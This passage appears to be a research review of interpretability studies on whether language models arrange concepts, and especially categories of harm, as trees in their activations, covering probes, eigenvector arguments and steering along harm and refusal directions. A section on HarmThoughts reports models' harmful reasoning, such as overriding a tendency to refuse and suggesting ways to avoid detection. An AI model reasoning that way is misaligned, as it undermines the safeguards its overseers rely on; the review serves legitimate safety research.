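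The version presented at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference covers more than 900 concepts in both Gemma and Meta's LLaMA-3. In the conference talk, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compared the cosines with path lengths in WordNet and with the cosines from shuffled vectors.

### Random word lists give the same right angles

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on concepts that should not have produced the same geometry. These included emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects. The nonsense categories showed the same right angles and kind of simplex as the animals. The animal categories kept their geometry even when the researchers replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

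The scores of joy words on the sadness direction clustered around zero, as they would if the two emotions were unrelated. This is a further problem because joy and sadness are opposites, so we might expect the scores to be negative.

Golechha and colleagues conclude that the original results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". One reason is that random vectors in such spaces are nearly perpendicular. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Whitening also makes token vectors more nearly perpendicular by spreading them evenly over all directions. It could make every pair exactly perpendicular if the space had as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, but Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens, so whitening can only approximate this.

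Their toy example has a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, whose vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Suppose we call a, b and c "bleggs", and d, e and f "rubes". The blegg vector is the average of a, b and c, and its squared length is 1/3. Its dot product with a is also 1/3, so the step from blegg to a is perpendicular to the blegg vector, just as the step from animal to bird is perpendicular to the animal vector.

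This works for any list of words, whatever they mean. If the word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the average of *n* of them has a squared length of 1/*n*, and its dot product with the average of any part of the list is also 1/*n*. The difference between the two averages is therefore at a right angle to the full list's average, because one list contains the other.

Simplices are even easier to obtain. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a handful of category vectors will form a simplex unless they line up very precisely.

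In the toy example, every pair of the six letters is √2 apart, so the distances fit a star tree with no nested groups. A set of concepts can therefore pass the parent–child test perfectly even if the distances between its lowest categories show no nesting. For example, finding that the step from "weapons" to "explosives" is perpendicular to the weapons vector would not by itself be evidence that a model arranges harm categories as a tree.

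### Park's reply

Park, the original study's first author, replied online that its experiments had lacked sufficient baselines and that a second version added them. When one baseline replaced each concept's true parent with a random one, the cosines between the step and the parent vector were no longer zero. Park took this as evidence that high dimension does not explain the result.

The random-parent baseline does not answer the objection. In the six-letter example, if we give the letter "a" the wrong parent, "rube", the cosine between the "rube" vector and the step from "rube" to "a" is −0.5, although the letters still mean nothing. The cosine is not zero because the "rube" list does not contain "a". The baseline therefore tests whether one word list contains another, which the researchers already knew.

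Park's other new baseline is better. It shuffles the output vectors among the words and leaves the word lists unchanged. Its value depends on whether the parent and child vectors come from the same words. If they do, shuffled vectors will still give right angles, for the reason above. If the researcher draws a separate 70% sample for each concept, some of the child's words will be missing from the parent's sample. If the word vectors are perpendicular and carry no meaning, and the parent list is twice as long as the child's, the expected cosine is then about −0.24. The cosine stays near zero only if the missing words share something with the ones in the sample.

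Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart ran this stricter version in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. In Gemma-2B, values stayed near zero for true parent–child pairs but moved away from zero for pairs with random parents or shuffled vectors.

The original study's check on unseen words supports the same conclusion. Unseen members of a nonsense list would score near zero, because the list gives no information about words outside it. Unseen animal words scored near 1, so animal words do share a direction. The criticism shows that the right angles and simplices are not evidence of hierarchy, but it does not undermine this finding. The finding supports the first of the four claims about hierarchy, that the categories are distinguishable. The table of cosines gives some support to the second, that related categories are closer together, but neither result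 tests whether the categories form a tree.

### Text statistics can produce a tree

Right angles may arise easily, but random vectors do not have similarities that fall steadily with distance in a taxonomy. Nava and Wyart explain how such similarities could arise from text. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other, and methods that learn from such patterns encode them in the geometry of word vectors.

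To measure how often two words appear together, they compare the observed probability *P*(*i*, *j*) with what we would expect if the words were unrelated:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = [*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)] / ½[*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)]

The score is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that do so three times as often. It cannot exceed 2. The researchers counted pairs of words up to 16 places apart in English Wikipedia, after removing all words except nouns, and gave closer pairs more weight.

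The average score fell roughly exponentially with distance in the WordNet tree. The fitted curve was 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*), where *d* is the number of links between two words. This gives 0.57 for a word and its immediate parent, 0.17 for siblings and 0.05 at three links. A score of 0.57 means two words appear together about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. The decline also held among pairs whose nearest shared category was at the same level, so it was not just a side effect of some pairs sharing a more specific category.

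Word2vec, an older method, gives each word a vector by learning which words appear near it. The dot product of two word vectors is close to the two words' score in the table, so we can work out the geometry of the vectors directly from the table.

Take four words in two branches: owl and eagle, trout and salmon. Let each word have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.6 with the other word in its branch and 0.3 with the words across:

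| | Owl | Eagle | Trout | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Eagle | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Trout | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Salmon | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this table is a pattern of four numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For example, the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates birds from fish. Multiplying the owl row by it gives 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.0. The other bird row also gives 1.0 and both fish rows give −1.0, which reproduces the original pattern, so the eigenvalue is 1.0.

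The eigenvalues are 2.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4. The largest has the eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1), which represents what all four words have in common. The other three eigenvectors each match one split in the tree. The one with eigenvalue 1.0 separates birds from fish, and the two with eigenvalue 0.4 separate owl from eagle and trout from salmon.

To get coordinates for the words, we scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue:

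| | Shared (2.2) | Birds or fish (1.0) | Owl or eagle (0.4) | Trout or salmon (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Eagle | 0.74 | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Trout | 0.74 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Salmon | 0.74 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.45 |

The dot products of these rows equal the original similarities, apart from rounding. The squared distances are 0.8 within a group and 1.4 between groups, which fit a tree exactly, with an inner branch of length 0.6. Keeping only the two largest components would place owl and eagle at the same point but still separate birds from fish, so broad categories need fewer dimensions than narrow ones.

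### The two theorems

Nava and Wyart prove that this pattern is general for trees in which every category splits in two and the broader categories are also words, as in organism, animal, bird. They assume that similarity depends only on distance in the tree.

According to their first theorem, such a table has two kinds of eigenvectors. Some give the same value to every word at the same level of generality. Each of the others belongs to a single split, with opposite signs on the split's two sides and zeros everywhere else. This follows from symmetry, because any word outside a split is equally far from matching words on the split's two sides, and the contributions of those words cancel.

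The second theorem orders the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, provided that similarity is positive and falls with distance. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives all the words the same sign. Among the splits, the leading eigenvalue of a higher split is at least as large as that of a lower one, because the table for a small subtree's split is contained in the corresponding table for a larger subtree. Enlarging a symmetric table in this way cannot reduce its largest eigenvalue.

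The curve from Wikipedia shows the effect on a seven-word tree, in which organism divides into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. The four largest eigenvalues are about 3.5, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.8. The first corresponds to the shared pattern, the second to the split between plants and animals, and the last two to the splits within plants and within animals.

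The researchers extend the first theorem and the ordering of the splits from binary trees to any tree where every category has the same number of children. Irregular trees, which include most of WordNet and nearly every harm taxonomy, follow the pattern only approximately.

### How well real vectors fit the prediction

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart drew 15-word trees from a set of 11,735 nouns, up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. They left out words they could not match to a single meaning. For each tree, they compared the leading components of the real vectors with the predicted ones. They compared these as groups because components with equal eigenvalues can mix. In the four-word example, any blend of the owl–eagle and trout–salmon patterns is an equally valid eigenvector.

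The word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's output vectors both matched the predictions well above chance. They also matched better than the shuffles across the whole vocabulary and the stricter shuffles within each small tree. Using smaller trees of seven words raised the number of usable starting words from 21 to 144, and for most of them the match was better than the within-tree shuffle.

The researchers also tested internal activations, giving Gemma-2B and a small Llama model single words as prompts and reading the middle layer. The match was still above both baselines but, in their words, "much weaker". They deliberately used the simplest possible prompt and did not search for the best layer, so a better set-up might give a stronger match.

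They also built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and ran the parent–child test on them. The steps were nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors, as in Gemma-2B. A model can therefore pass the stricter version of the test without any special mechanism for hierarchy. This does not show that Gemma-2B acquired its geometry this way, because the theory covers word2vec and not the training of a modern language model.

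None of their baselines is a rival geometry, such as a grid. Suppose the four animals differed in two independent attributes, bird or fish and large or small. Words that share only the first attribute could have a similarity of 0.6, words that share only the second 0.5, and words that share neither 0.1. The eigenvalues would be 2.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0. The two largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors are the same as for the tree. Only the smaller two differ, because the tree has a separate split of 0.4 within each branch, while the grid has one split of 0.8, by size, that runs through both. A plot of a model's first few components can therefore separate birds from fish without showing whether the underlying structure is a tree or a grid.

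Nava and Wyart expect hierarchical and attribute-based structures to exist side by side. They cite earlier work in which discrete attributes such as gender produce parallelograms and continuous ones such as the time of year produce circles. A word can have a place in a taxonomy as well as attributes that cut across it, and so could a harm category.

### Linear maps from child to parent

Output vectors are also limited to single tokens. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) instead studied internal layers, using names that take several tokens, such as Babe Ruth. Their five hierarchies covered locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

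When a model reads "Tokyo is part of", it computes an activation for Tokyo in an earlier layer and one for Japan in a later layer. The researchers approximated this computation with a separate linear map for each level of each hierarchy. They ran the map backwards to get a direction for "part of Japan" among the activations for places. They tested the maps on branches they had not used for fitting. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

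The first score is how often the nearest direction belonged to the correct parent. The second is how often steering succeeded. In a steering test, the researchers subtract the direction for France from the activation for Paris, add the one for Germany, and check whether the model now rates Germany as more likely than France. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Correct parent | Successful steering |
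|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's activations | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Linear map | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Two controls provide convincing evidence for this result. Random directions of the same length steered the model successfully in only 0.14% of cases. When the researchers shuffled parent concepts among child concepts at the same level, accuracy across the four models fell from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02.

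The method in the table that most resembles a category mean is the weakest. A study of harm categories that relies on category means might therefore miss structure that a better method would find.

A map could identify parents accurately and still steer poorly. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the map identified the right parent 80% of the time, but steering worked only 12% of the time. Maps fitted on one hierarchy often identified parents in another, but their directions steered poorly there. The directions that affect predictions therefore seem largely specific to each subject.

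The researchers then tested whether changing one link changes the rest of the hierarchy. If Tokyo's parent becomes France, its region should become Western Europe and its continent Europe. If its parent becomes China, the region and continent should stay the same. In one successful case, they changed Tiberias's parent from Israel to Morocco, and the model then rated Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia.

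When Sakata and colleagues edited a location's country in Llama 3.1 8B in a way that should also have changed its region and continent, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When a region or continent should have stayed the same, it did in 85% of cases. If changes travelled upwards from country to region to continent, we would expect the country to change most often, but it changed least often. The researchers do not claim that changes spread this way, or that an edit rewrites the whole tree.

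Of these studies, this one comes closest to supporting claim four, that a model uses its hierarchy. An equivalent experiment on harms would move a request from explosives to phishing and check whether the model also changed the broad category from weapons to fraud.

### Probes for depth and distance

A model can also work with a hierarchy that it first sees in the prompt. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models small binary trees with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another. They then trained two probes on the activations for the nodes in each answer. The first was trained to find a projection in which straight-line distances matched the number of links between nodes, and the second to find a direction that gave each node's depth.

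No representation in flat space can exactly match the distances in a branching tree, counted in links. A node with three neighbours is one link from each of them, and the neighbours are two links from one another. The node would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs of neighbours, which is impossible. The probe is therefore fitted to approximate the distances as closely as possible.

In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, both probes clearly outperformed the same probes tested against shuffled nodes, especially in layers 25 to 35. They did better on problems the model solved correctly. The distance probe generalized well from trees with one or two levels below the root to trees with three or four, but the depth probe generalized poorly, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3.

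To test whether the model depended on this information, the researchers removed the six dimensions that the probes had found. Accuracy on the problems fell about as much as when they removed the six directions of greatest variation in the model's reasoning. This suggests that the dimensions matter for solving the problems, although they may carry other information as well.

Results on less artificial problems were weaker. In school mathematics problems, where another language model had inferred the hierarchy of reasoning steps, the distance probe's correlation was only 0.29. Removing the distance dimensions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for removing random dimensions. In a chat model of the same size, accuracy fell by 33.8 and 6.2 points, respectively. On a third set of hierarchical tasks, the effects were mixed.

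Dawes and colleagues trained their probe to find a projection that looks like a tree, so the distances between the full activations might not fit a tree. For harm categories, a similar probe could show that information about the taxonomy is present and easy to extract, but not that the distances between full activations are nested, which a test on a table of those distances could check.

### What text statistics predict for harm words

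If Nava and Wyart are right, a tree of harm topics could exist without safety training. "Grenade" and "rifle" probably appear in the same articles more often than "grenade" and "phishing". If the similarity were 0.6 between two weapons words or two fraud words, and 0.3 between a weapons word and a fraud word, the eigenvalues would be the same as for the birds and fish. The largest split would separate weapons from fraud, and smaller splits would separate explosives from firearms, and phishing from identity theft.

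If the tree comes from the topics of the prompts, it should also appear in a model without safety training, in word2vec, and with harmless prompts on the same topics, such as quarry blasting, target shooting, spam filters and credit monitoring. If subtracting matched harmless prompts from the harmful ones removes the tree, its source was probably the topic. Any hierarchy that safety training adds should appear as a difference between the same model before and after that training.

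The most useful cases for testing whether a model has learned a policy are those where a written taxonomy doesn't group categories by topic. The MLCommons list, for example, groups illegal firearm manufacture with fraud rather than with high-yield explosives. If firearms share more contexts in text with explosives than with fraud, a model that learned only from text should group firearms with explosives. Activations that followed the MLCommons grouping instead would be hard to explain by word statistics, so they would be much better evidence of a learned policy than a match in cases where the taxonomy follows topic.

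However, the tree that text produces may not be the obvious one. If crime reports mention firearms more often with drug dealing than with explosives, firearms could end up in a branch with drugs. Harm categories also differ from the nouns in WordNet. An owl is a kind of bird, but phishing is related to identity theft partly because it is often a means of committing it. The theory would apply to harm categories only if their similarities also fell with distance in some tree, and researchers would have to measure whether they do.

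## How are types of harm arranged in activation space?

Most studies of harm types compare each category with harmless prompts rather than with other categories, so they are better at showing what harms have in common than which harms belong together. A search found no studies that fit a tree to the mean activations of harm categories. The existing evidence concerns the weaker claims that categories can be distinguished and that some lie closer together than others.

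### Fifty-five probes

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories of harm, such as employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned to tell ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones taken from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. They trained probes at every layer, using the output of the attention step (the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens) for every token in a prompt. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they repeated most of the experiments on Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

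The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data, but the test was small: only a tenth of the data, or one prompt out of ten, was held out. If the researchers split the data by token instead of by prompt, tokens from the same prompt could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

For a harder test, the researchers used 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems. They combined the 55 probes into one detector, which flagged a prompt if any probe did. Average accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The detector usually classified the mathematics problems as safe but missed many harmful requests, especially in the earliest and latest layers.

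None of the probes had to distinguish one harm from another. A weapons probe and a phishing probe could use the same direction and both score 90%. The accuracy shows that the model represents harmful prompts differently from harmless ones, but it does not establish even the first claim for the 55 subcategories.

Some of the probes seem to have been very similar, since nearly the same words activated them. The researchers scored every word in 300 prompts from another dataset and listed the top ten for several probes. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". The remaining word is "terrorism" for weapons and "hardware" for data theft. The probes also gave high scores to alarming words used harmlessly, such as "threat" in a weather report about thunderstorms.

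### How a tree can hide behind one direction

Shah and colleagues then measured how many dimensions are needed to describe the 55 probes. They stacked the probes' weight vectors into a table and applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by their share of the vectors' total squared length, or energy. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that together account for a chosen share of the energy. In Llama, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the energy in every layer except the second-to-last. The pattern in Qwen was similar, but the shares were lower.

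This result implies that the probes are very similar. If 55 vectors have the same length and every pair has cosine *c*, the first direction accounts for (1 + 54*c*)/55 of the energy, so reaching 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95. Using the same harmless prompts for every category explains part of the similarity, since it can give unrelated categories a cosine of 0.5, but at that cosine the first direction would account for only 51% of the energy. If each probe were the direction from the harmless mean to a category mean, a cosine of 0.95 would require the harmless mean to be about three times as far from each category mean as the category means are from one another.

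It is tempting to conclude that a space with an effective rank of one has no room for a tree. But the first direction mostly reflects what all the categories share, and a tree depends on how they differ. Suppose the directions for explosives and firearms have a cosine of 0.97, as do those for phishing and identity theft, and every pair across the two branches has 0.95:

| | Explosives | Firearms | Phishing | Identity theft |
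|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Firearms | 0.97 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Phishing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Identity theft | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 3.87, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.03. The first is 97% of the total, so the effective rank at 95% is one. The eigenvectors are the same as in the example of birds and fish. The first represents what all four categories share, and the other three, whose eigenvalues make up the remaining 3%, represent the splits in the tree.

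The squared distances nevertheless fit a tree exactly. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cosine), so it is 0.06 between vectors in the same group (weapons or fraud) and 0.10 between vectors in different groups. The three sums in the four-point condition are 0.12, 0.20 and 0.20. The two largest are equal, so delta is zero. The inner branch, which separates weapons from fraud, has a length of 0.04 and is the longest in the tree, since each outer branch has a length of 0.03.

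A star and a grid can have the same first eigenvalue. In the grid below, the cosine is 0.97 for pairs that share a topic, 0.96 for pairs that share another attribute, such as the number of victims, and 0.94 for pairs that share neither.

| Arrangement | Eigenvalues | Delta | Inner branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 3.87, 0.07, 0.03, 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Star, with every cosine 0.957 | 3.87, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
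| Grid | 3.87, 0.07, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 (estimate) |

The effective rank at 95% is one in all three cases, so it is not evidence for or against a tree. A researcher looking for a tree would have to subtract the average direction and study the remainder. In this example, that requires measurements precise enough to distinguish a cosine of 0.97 from one of 0.95, and ten prompts per subcategory are unlikely to be enough.

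Shah and colleagues found further signs that one direction does not contain all the information about harm. They removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy in Llama fell only from about 90% to 87%. The new probes' directions were also largely similar to each other, and the first direction accounted for at least 84% of their energy in every layer. But the new probes were also trained to distinguish each subcategory from harmless prompts, so they do not show how the harms differ.

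### A test against CatQA's own groups

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues checked whether the 55 weight vectors clustered by CatQA's 11 broad categories. They grouped the vectors with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, and compared the groups with CatQA's categories using the adjusted Rand index. This index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Across Llama's 32 layers, it averaged 0.0003 and reached at most 0.072.

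This is the most direct comparison of the model's arrangement with a written harm taxonomy, and it found no match. At least for CatQA and these probes, this is evidence against the first half of claim four, that the model's tree matches the written one.

However, this evidence is weak. The probes were trained only to separate harmful from harmless prompts, so their weights may not reflect the differences between types of harm. With so few prompts, noise could also have hidden real groups.

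CatQA's own groups may also explain the mismatch. The taxonomy divides weapons between illegal activity and physical harm, and it separates financial fraud from scamming, and data theft from identity theft. A model could reasonably place the near-synonyms in each of the last two pairs together, which would not match CatQA's groups. A fairer test would use several taxonomies, or measure whether such pairs are closer together than the average pair.

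The researchers also tested whether the directions affected the model's behaviour. They removed all 55 from five layers and gave the model 100 harmful requests. The share of safe responses rose from 89% to 91%, and removing only the dominant direction had the same effect. Steering the model away from the dominant direction could raise it to 100%. Neither experiment tested whether the model treats one type of harm differently from another.

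### What remains after removing general harm

Park and colleagues removed the shared component deliberately. For each of CatQA's 11 broad categories, they computed a category direction from 100 matched pairs of prompts, with 20 pairs from each subcategory. They did the same for a pool of prompts from all the categories, which gave a general harm direction. They then subtracted from each category direction the part that lay along general harm:

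residual = *v*(category) − [*v*(category) · *g*] *g*

Here *g* is the general harm direction, scaled to length 1.

In the four-category example, this step would make the tree much easier to see. If *g* is the average direction, the cosines of 0.97 within a branch become 0.08, and the cosines of 0.95 across branches become −0.54. For the star, every cosine becomes −0.33. Some cosines must be negative because the four residuals add up to zero, so a negative value does not mean that two harms are opposites.

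Park and colleagues used their residuals for steering, which helps identify what the residuals contain. In all three models, the residuals for hate, harassment and violence and for adult content had the largest effect on whether the model judged a harmless instruction to be potentially harmful. Those for fraud, malware, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect. The order of the 11 categories was similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Park and colleagues did not compare the residuals with one another, so their results do not bear on claims two or three.

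The researchers conclude that some residuals represent harmfulness, while others mainly represent the category's subject matter. A tree built from these residuals could therefore group categories partly by topic. Matched prompts reduce this problem but cannot remove it. If the harmful prompt is about growing cannabis and its partner is about tomatoes, the two differ in whether they involve drugs as well as in harmful intent.

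One result resembles a link between levels of a hierarchy. Adding a category's residual at one layer usually made activations in later layers more similar to general harm, even though the residual was perpendicular to general harm at that layer. The effect was larger than for five random perpendicular directions. The model may be inferring general harm from a specific kind of harm, much as it could infer "animal" from "owl". But the experiment has only two levels, the 11 categories and general harm, and a star tree also has both.

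### Do harm directions vary by category?

Park and colleagues built on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes the standard tokens that a chat model's template adds after the instruction.

Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones at the end of the instruction, but closer to accepted harmless requests at the end of the template. The first position therefore seems mainly to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

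To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers added each to a model's activations and asked the model whether a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, could cause harm. The harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while the refusal direction generally left it at no.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* has the result most relevant to a taxonomy. According to the researchers' summary, the direction for harmfulness can depend on the type of risk, whereas the direction for refusal changes less between types. Harm types can't be arranged at all unless their directions differ, but directions can differ without forming groups, as in a star arrangement.

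The choice of token may account for some of the difference. The last token of an instruction can be any word, so its activation is likely to reflect the wording and topic of the request, while the last token of the template is the same for every prompt. We might therefore expect directions to vary more at the end of the instruction even if the model has no separate representation of harm types.

### Seven categories over the course of training

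Maruyama and Pace followed harm directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open language model. They used 39 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at stages from the random starting state to the finished chat model. Their harmful prompts came from the seven most common BeaverTails categories, with 1,000 prompts per category for computing directions and about 150 for testing. The harmless prompts again came from Alpaca. They measured everything at layer 15, which had best separated harmful from harmless prompts in the finished model.

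In pairwise comparisons of the seven directions at six of the checkpoints, four categories formed a relatively tight cluster throughout: drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime, and violence. Privacy violation was the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination were between it and the cluster. This supports claim two in a limited sense, since some categories are consistently closer to each other than to the rest.

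The pattern was already visible at step 0, before any training. An untrained network has no concept of crime or privacy, but it gives different activations to different words. At least part of the arrangement must therefore come from vocabulary, sentence structure or other features of the datasets. Most studies of harm directions lack this valuable null comparison.

The pairwise similarities changed most between step 0 and step 100,000 of training and were much more stable afterward. When the developers later fine-tuned the model on example conversations, privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction, but the categories did not merge. These results suggest that training on text creates most of the structure and that safety training has only a small role in it.

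Even an untrained network with random weights can appear to detect harmful prompts. Detection scores here are measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so chance is 0.5. The scores were already close to the maximum near the start of training. After a language model reworded the test prompts, scores at early checkpoints fell to about 0.6–0.8 for some categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. The untrained model scored close to chance only on a dataset where the harmless prompts were edited versions of the harmful ones, with the same structure.

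Privacy may therefore be an outlier because of how people wrote those prompts. BeaverTails also allows several labels per item, which could make some categories look more similar than they are. If the same prompt counted as both violence and non-violent crime, it would pull the means of those two categories closer together.

A tight cluster with outliers also doesn't require nesting. In the following star tree, the four categories in the cluster have branches of length 1, hate speech and discrimination have branches of length 2, and privacy has a branch of length 3:

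| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| Violence and financial crime | 2 |
| Violence and hate speech | 3 |
| Violence and privacy | 4 |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 4 |
| Hate speech and privacy | 5 |

This star has the same general pattern as the Olmo results, although no two categories share a branch. Two categories share a branch when they are closer to each other than their distances from everything else would predict. For violence, financial crime, hate speech and discrimination, all three sums in the four-point condition are 6, so the inner branch has length zero. If hate speech and discrimination were 3 apart instead of 4, the sums would be 5, 6 and 6, and the two would share an inner branch of length 0.5.

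Maruyama and Pace have published their category means and directions, so other researchers could run this test. Seven categories form only 35 sets of four and 945 fully branching trees, few enough to check every one. Comparing the results at step 0 with those for the finished model would show whether training added any inner branches.

### Harmful behaviours in reasoning

A taxonomy can also describe what a model does while it produces a harmful answer. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the written reasoning of four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,018 cases in which the reasoning was at least partly harmful. They divided the text into 56,931 sentences and assigned each to one of 16 behaviours, such as overriding a tendency to refuse, breaking a harmful task into steps or suggesting ways to avoid detection. Eight people labelled 691 sentences to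 refine the definitions, and a language model then labelled the full dataset.

The taxonomy merges 16 behaviours into six groups, then into harmful, safety-preserving and neutral behaviour, and finally into harmful and safe. These levels make it a natural place to look for nesting, although the categories describe what a sentence does rather than the topic of harm.

The researchers averaged the activations in each sentence and trained classifiers to recognise the behaviours from these averages. They measured performance with macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights every category equally. At each model's best layer, linear probes scored between 0.46 and 0.50 on the 16 behaviours and above 0.85 on telling harmful from safe. The correct behaviour was among the probes' top five guesses about 97% of the time. This is good evidence for claim one.

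Merging categories makes any classification easier, so the improvement with broader categories doesn't by itself show that the probes mostly confuse behaviours in the same branch. One of the probes chose the correct behaviour for 64% of sentences. Suppose it was equally accurate for every behaviour and its errors were spread evenly over the other 15. Ten of the behaviours are harmful, and they cover about 69% of the sentences. Merging the labels into harmful and safe, with neutral behaviours counted as safe, would then raise accuracy to about 83% without any tendency to confuse related behaviours. A proper null comparison would merge the 16 behaviours at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones and check whether the real groups score higher.

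Kakkar and colleagues also compared the directions for four selected pairs of behaviours and found them nearly perpendicular in at least some layers. The directions for providing harmful knowledge and concealing harm, for instance, were perpendicular throughout one of the models, although both behaviours are harmful. They conclude that the model distinguishes between ways of being harmful.

However, equally spaced categories would give almost the same result. In the simplest of the three methods, a behaviour's direction runs from the average of all the other behaviours to its own average. If the 16 behaviours were the same size and equally far apart, every pair of these directions would have a cosine of −1/15, or about −0.07. If the directions started from a shared harmless baseline instead, the same arrangement would give 0.5. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore as consistent with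 a star as with a set of separate concepts. Higher cosines within groups than between them would support claim two, but each of the four pairs combined behaviours from two different groups out of the six.

### The layer where harm becomes visible

A tree found at one layer might not exist at another, because a model's representation of a request changes from layer to layer. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) measured how early in the network different harms become detectable. At each layer, they found the direction that best separated harmful prompts from safe ones, allowing for the variation within each group. They computed the cosine between this direction and the activation of a prompt's last token. The onset layer is the first layer where the cosine exceeds a threshold.

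These are the average onset layers for two models with 32 layers each:

| Type of prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Cyberattack | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| Direct harmful request | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 |

The order is the same in both models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one network. But not every row is a type of harm. Jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards, and direct requests are ways of asking, and either could involve violence or a cyberattack.

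The numbers also depend on using a single direction for harm in general. The onset for stereotypes is at layer 19, but the model may represent them earlier in another direction. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that one direction is not enough for diffuse harms that depend on culture. Among the harm categories, stereotypes also had the least consistent growth in alignment with the harm direction. In Llama, their cosine with it rose in 58% of the steps from one layer to the next, compared with 81% for violence and 49% for harmless prompts.

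Onset layers cannot show whether the categories form a tree, because they give each category a single number, and points on a line always satisfy the four-point condition for a tree. Violence and hate speech have similar onset layers, but their activations could still be far apart.

*Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) suggests that the categories' relative positions may change with depth. It used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with harm at four layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured how strongly four types of HarmBench request activated them. At layer 3, activation was weak and similar for all four types. At layer 7, it was strong for drugs and phishing. At layer 11, it was strongest for phishing and had risen for disinformation. At layer 15, it was strong for malware, drugs and phishing. The study measured activation levels, not distances between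 categories, but its results are a reason to test several layers before claiming that a model has one fixed arrangement.

### Features shared between categories

Sparse autoencoders could in principle reveal a tree more directly. If a model represents harms as a tree, some features should respond to a whole branch, such as weapons, and others only to explosives or only to firearms. Any two features would then either share no categories, or one would respond to every category the other does. Two features would break this rule if both responded to explosives, but only the first responded to firearms and only the second to a mass phishing campaign. This could happen if the first represented weapons and the second represented harms with many victims.

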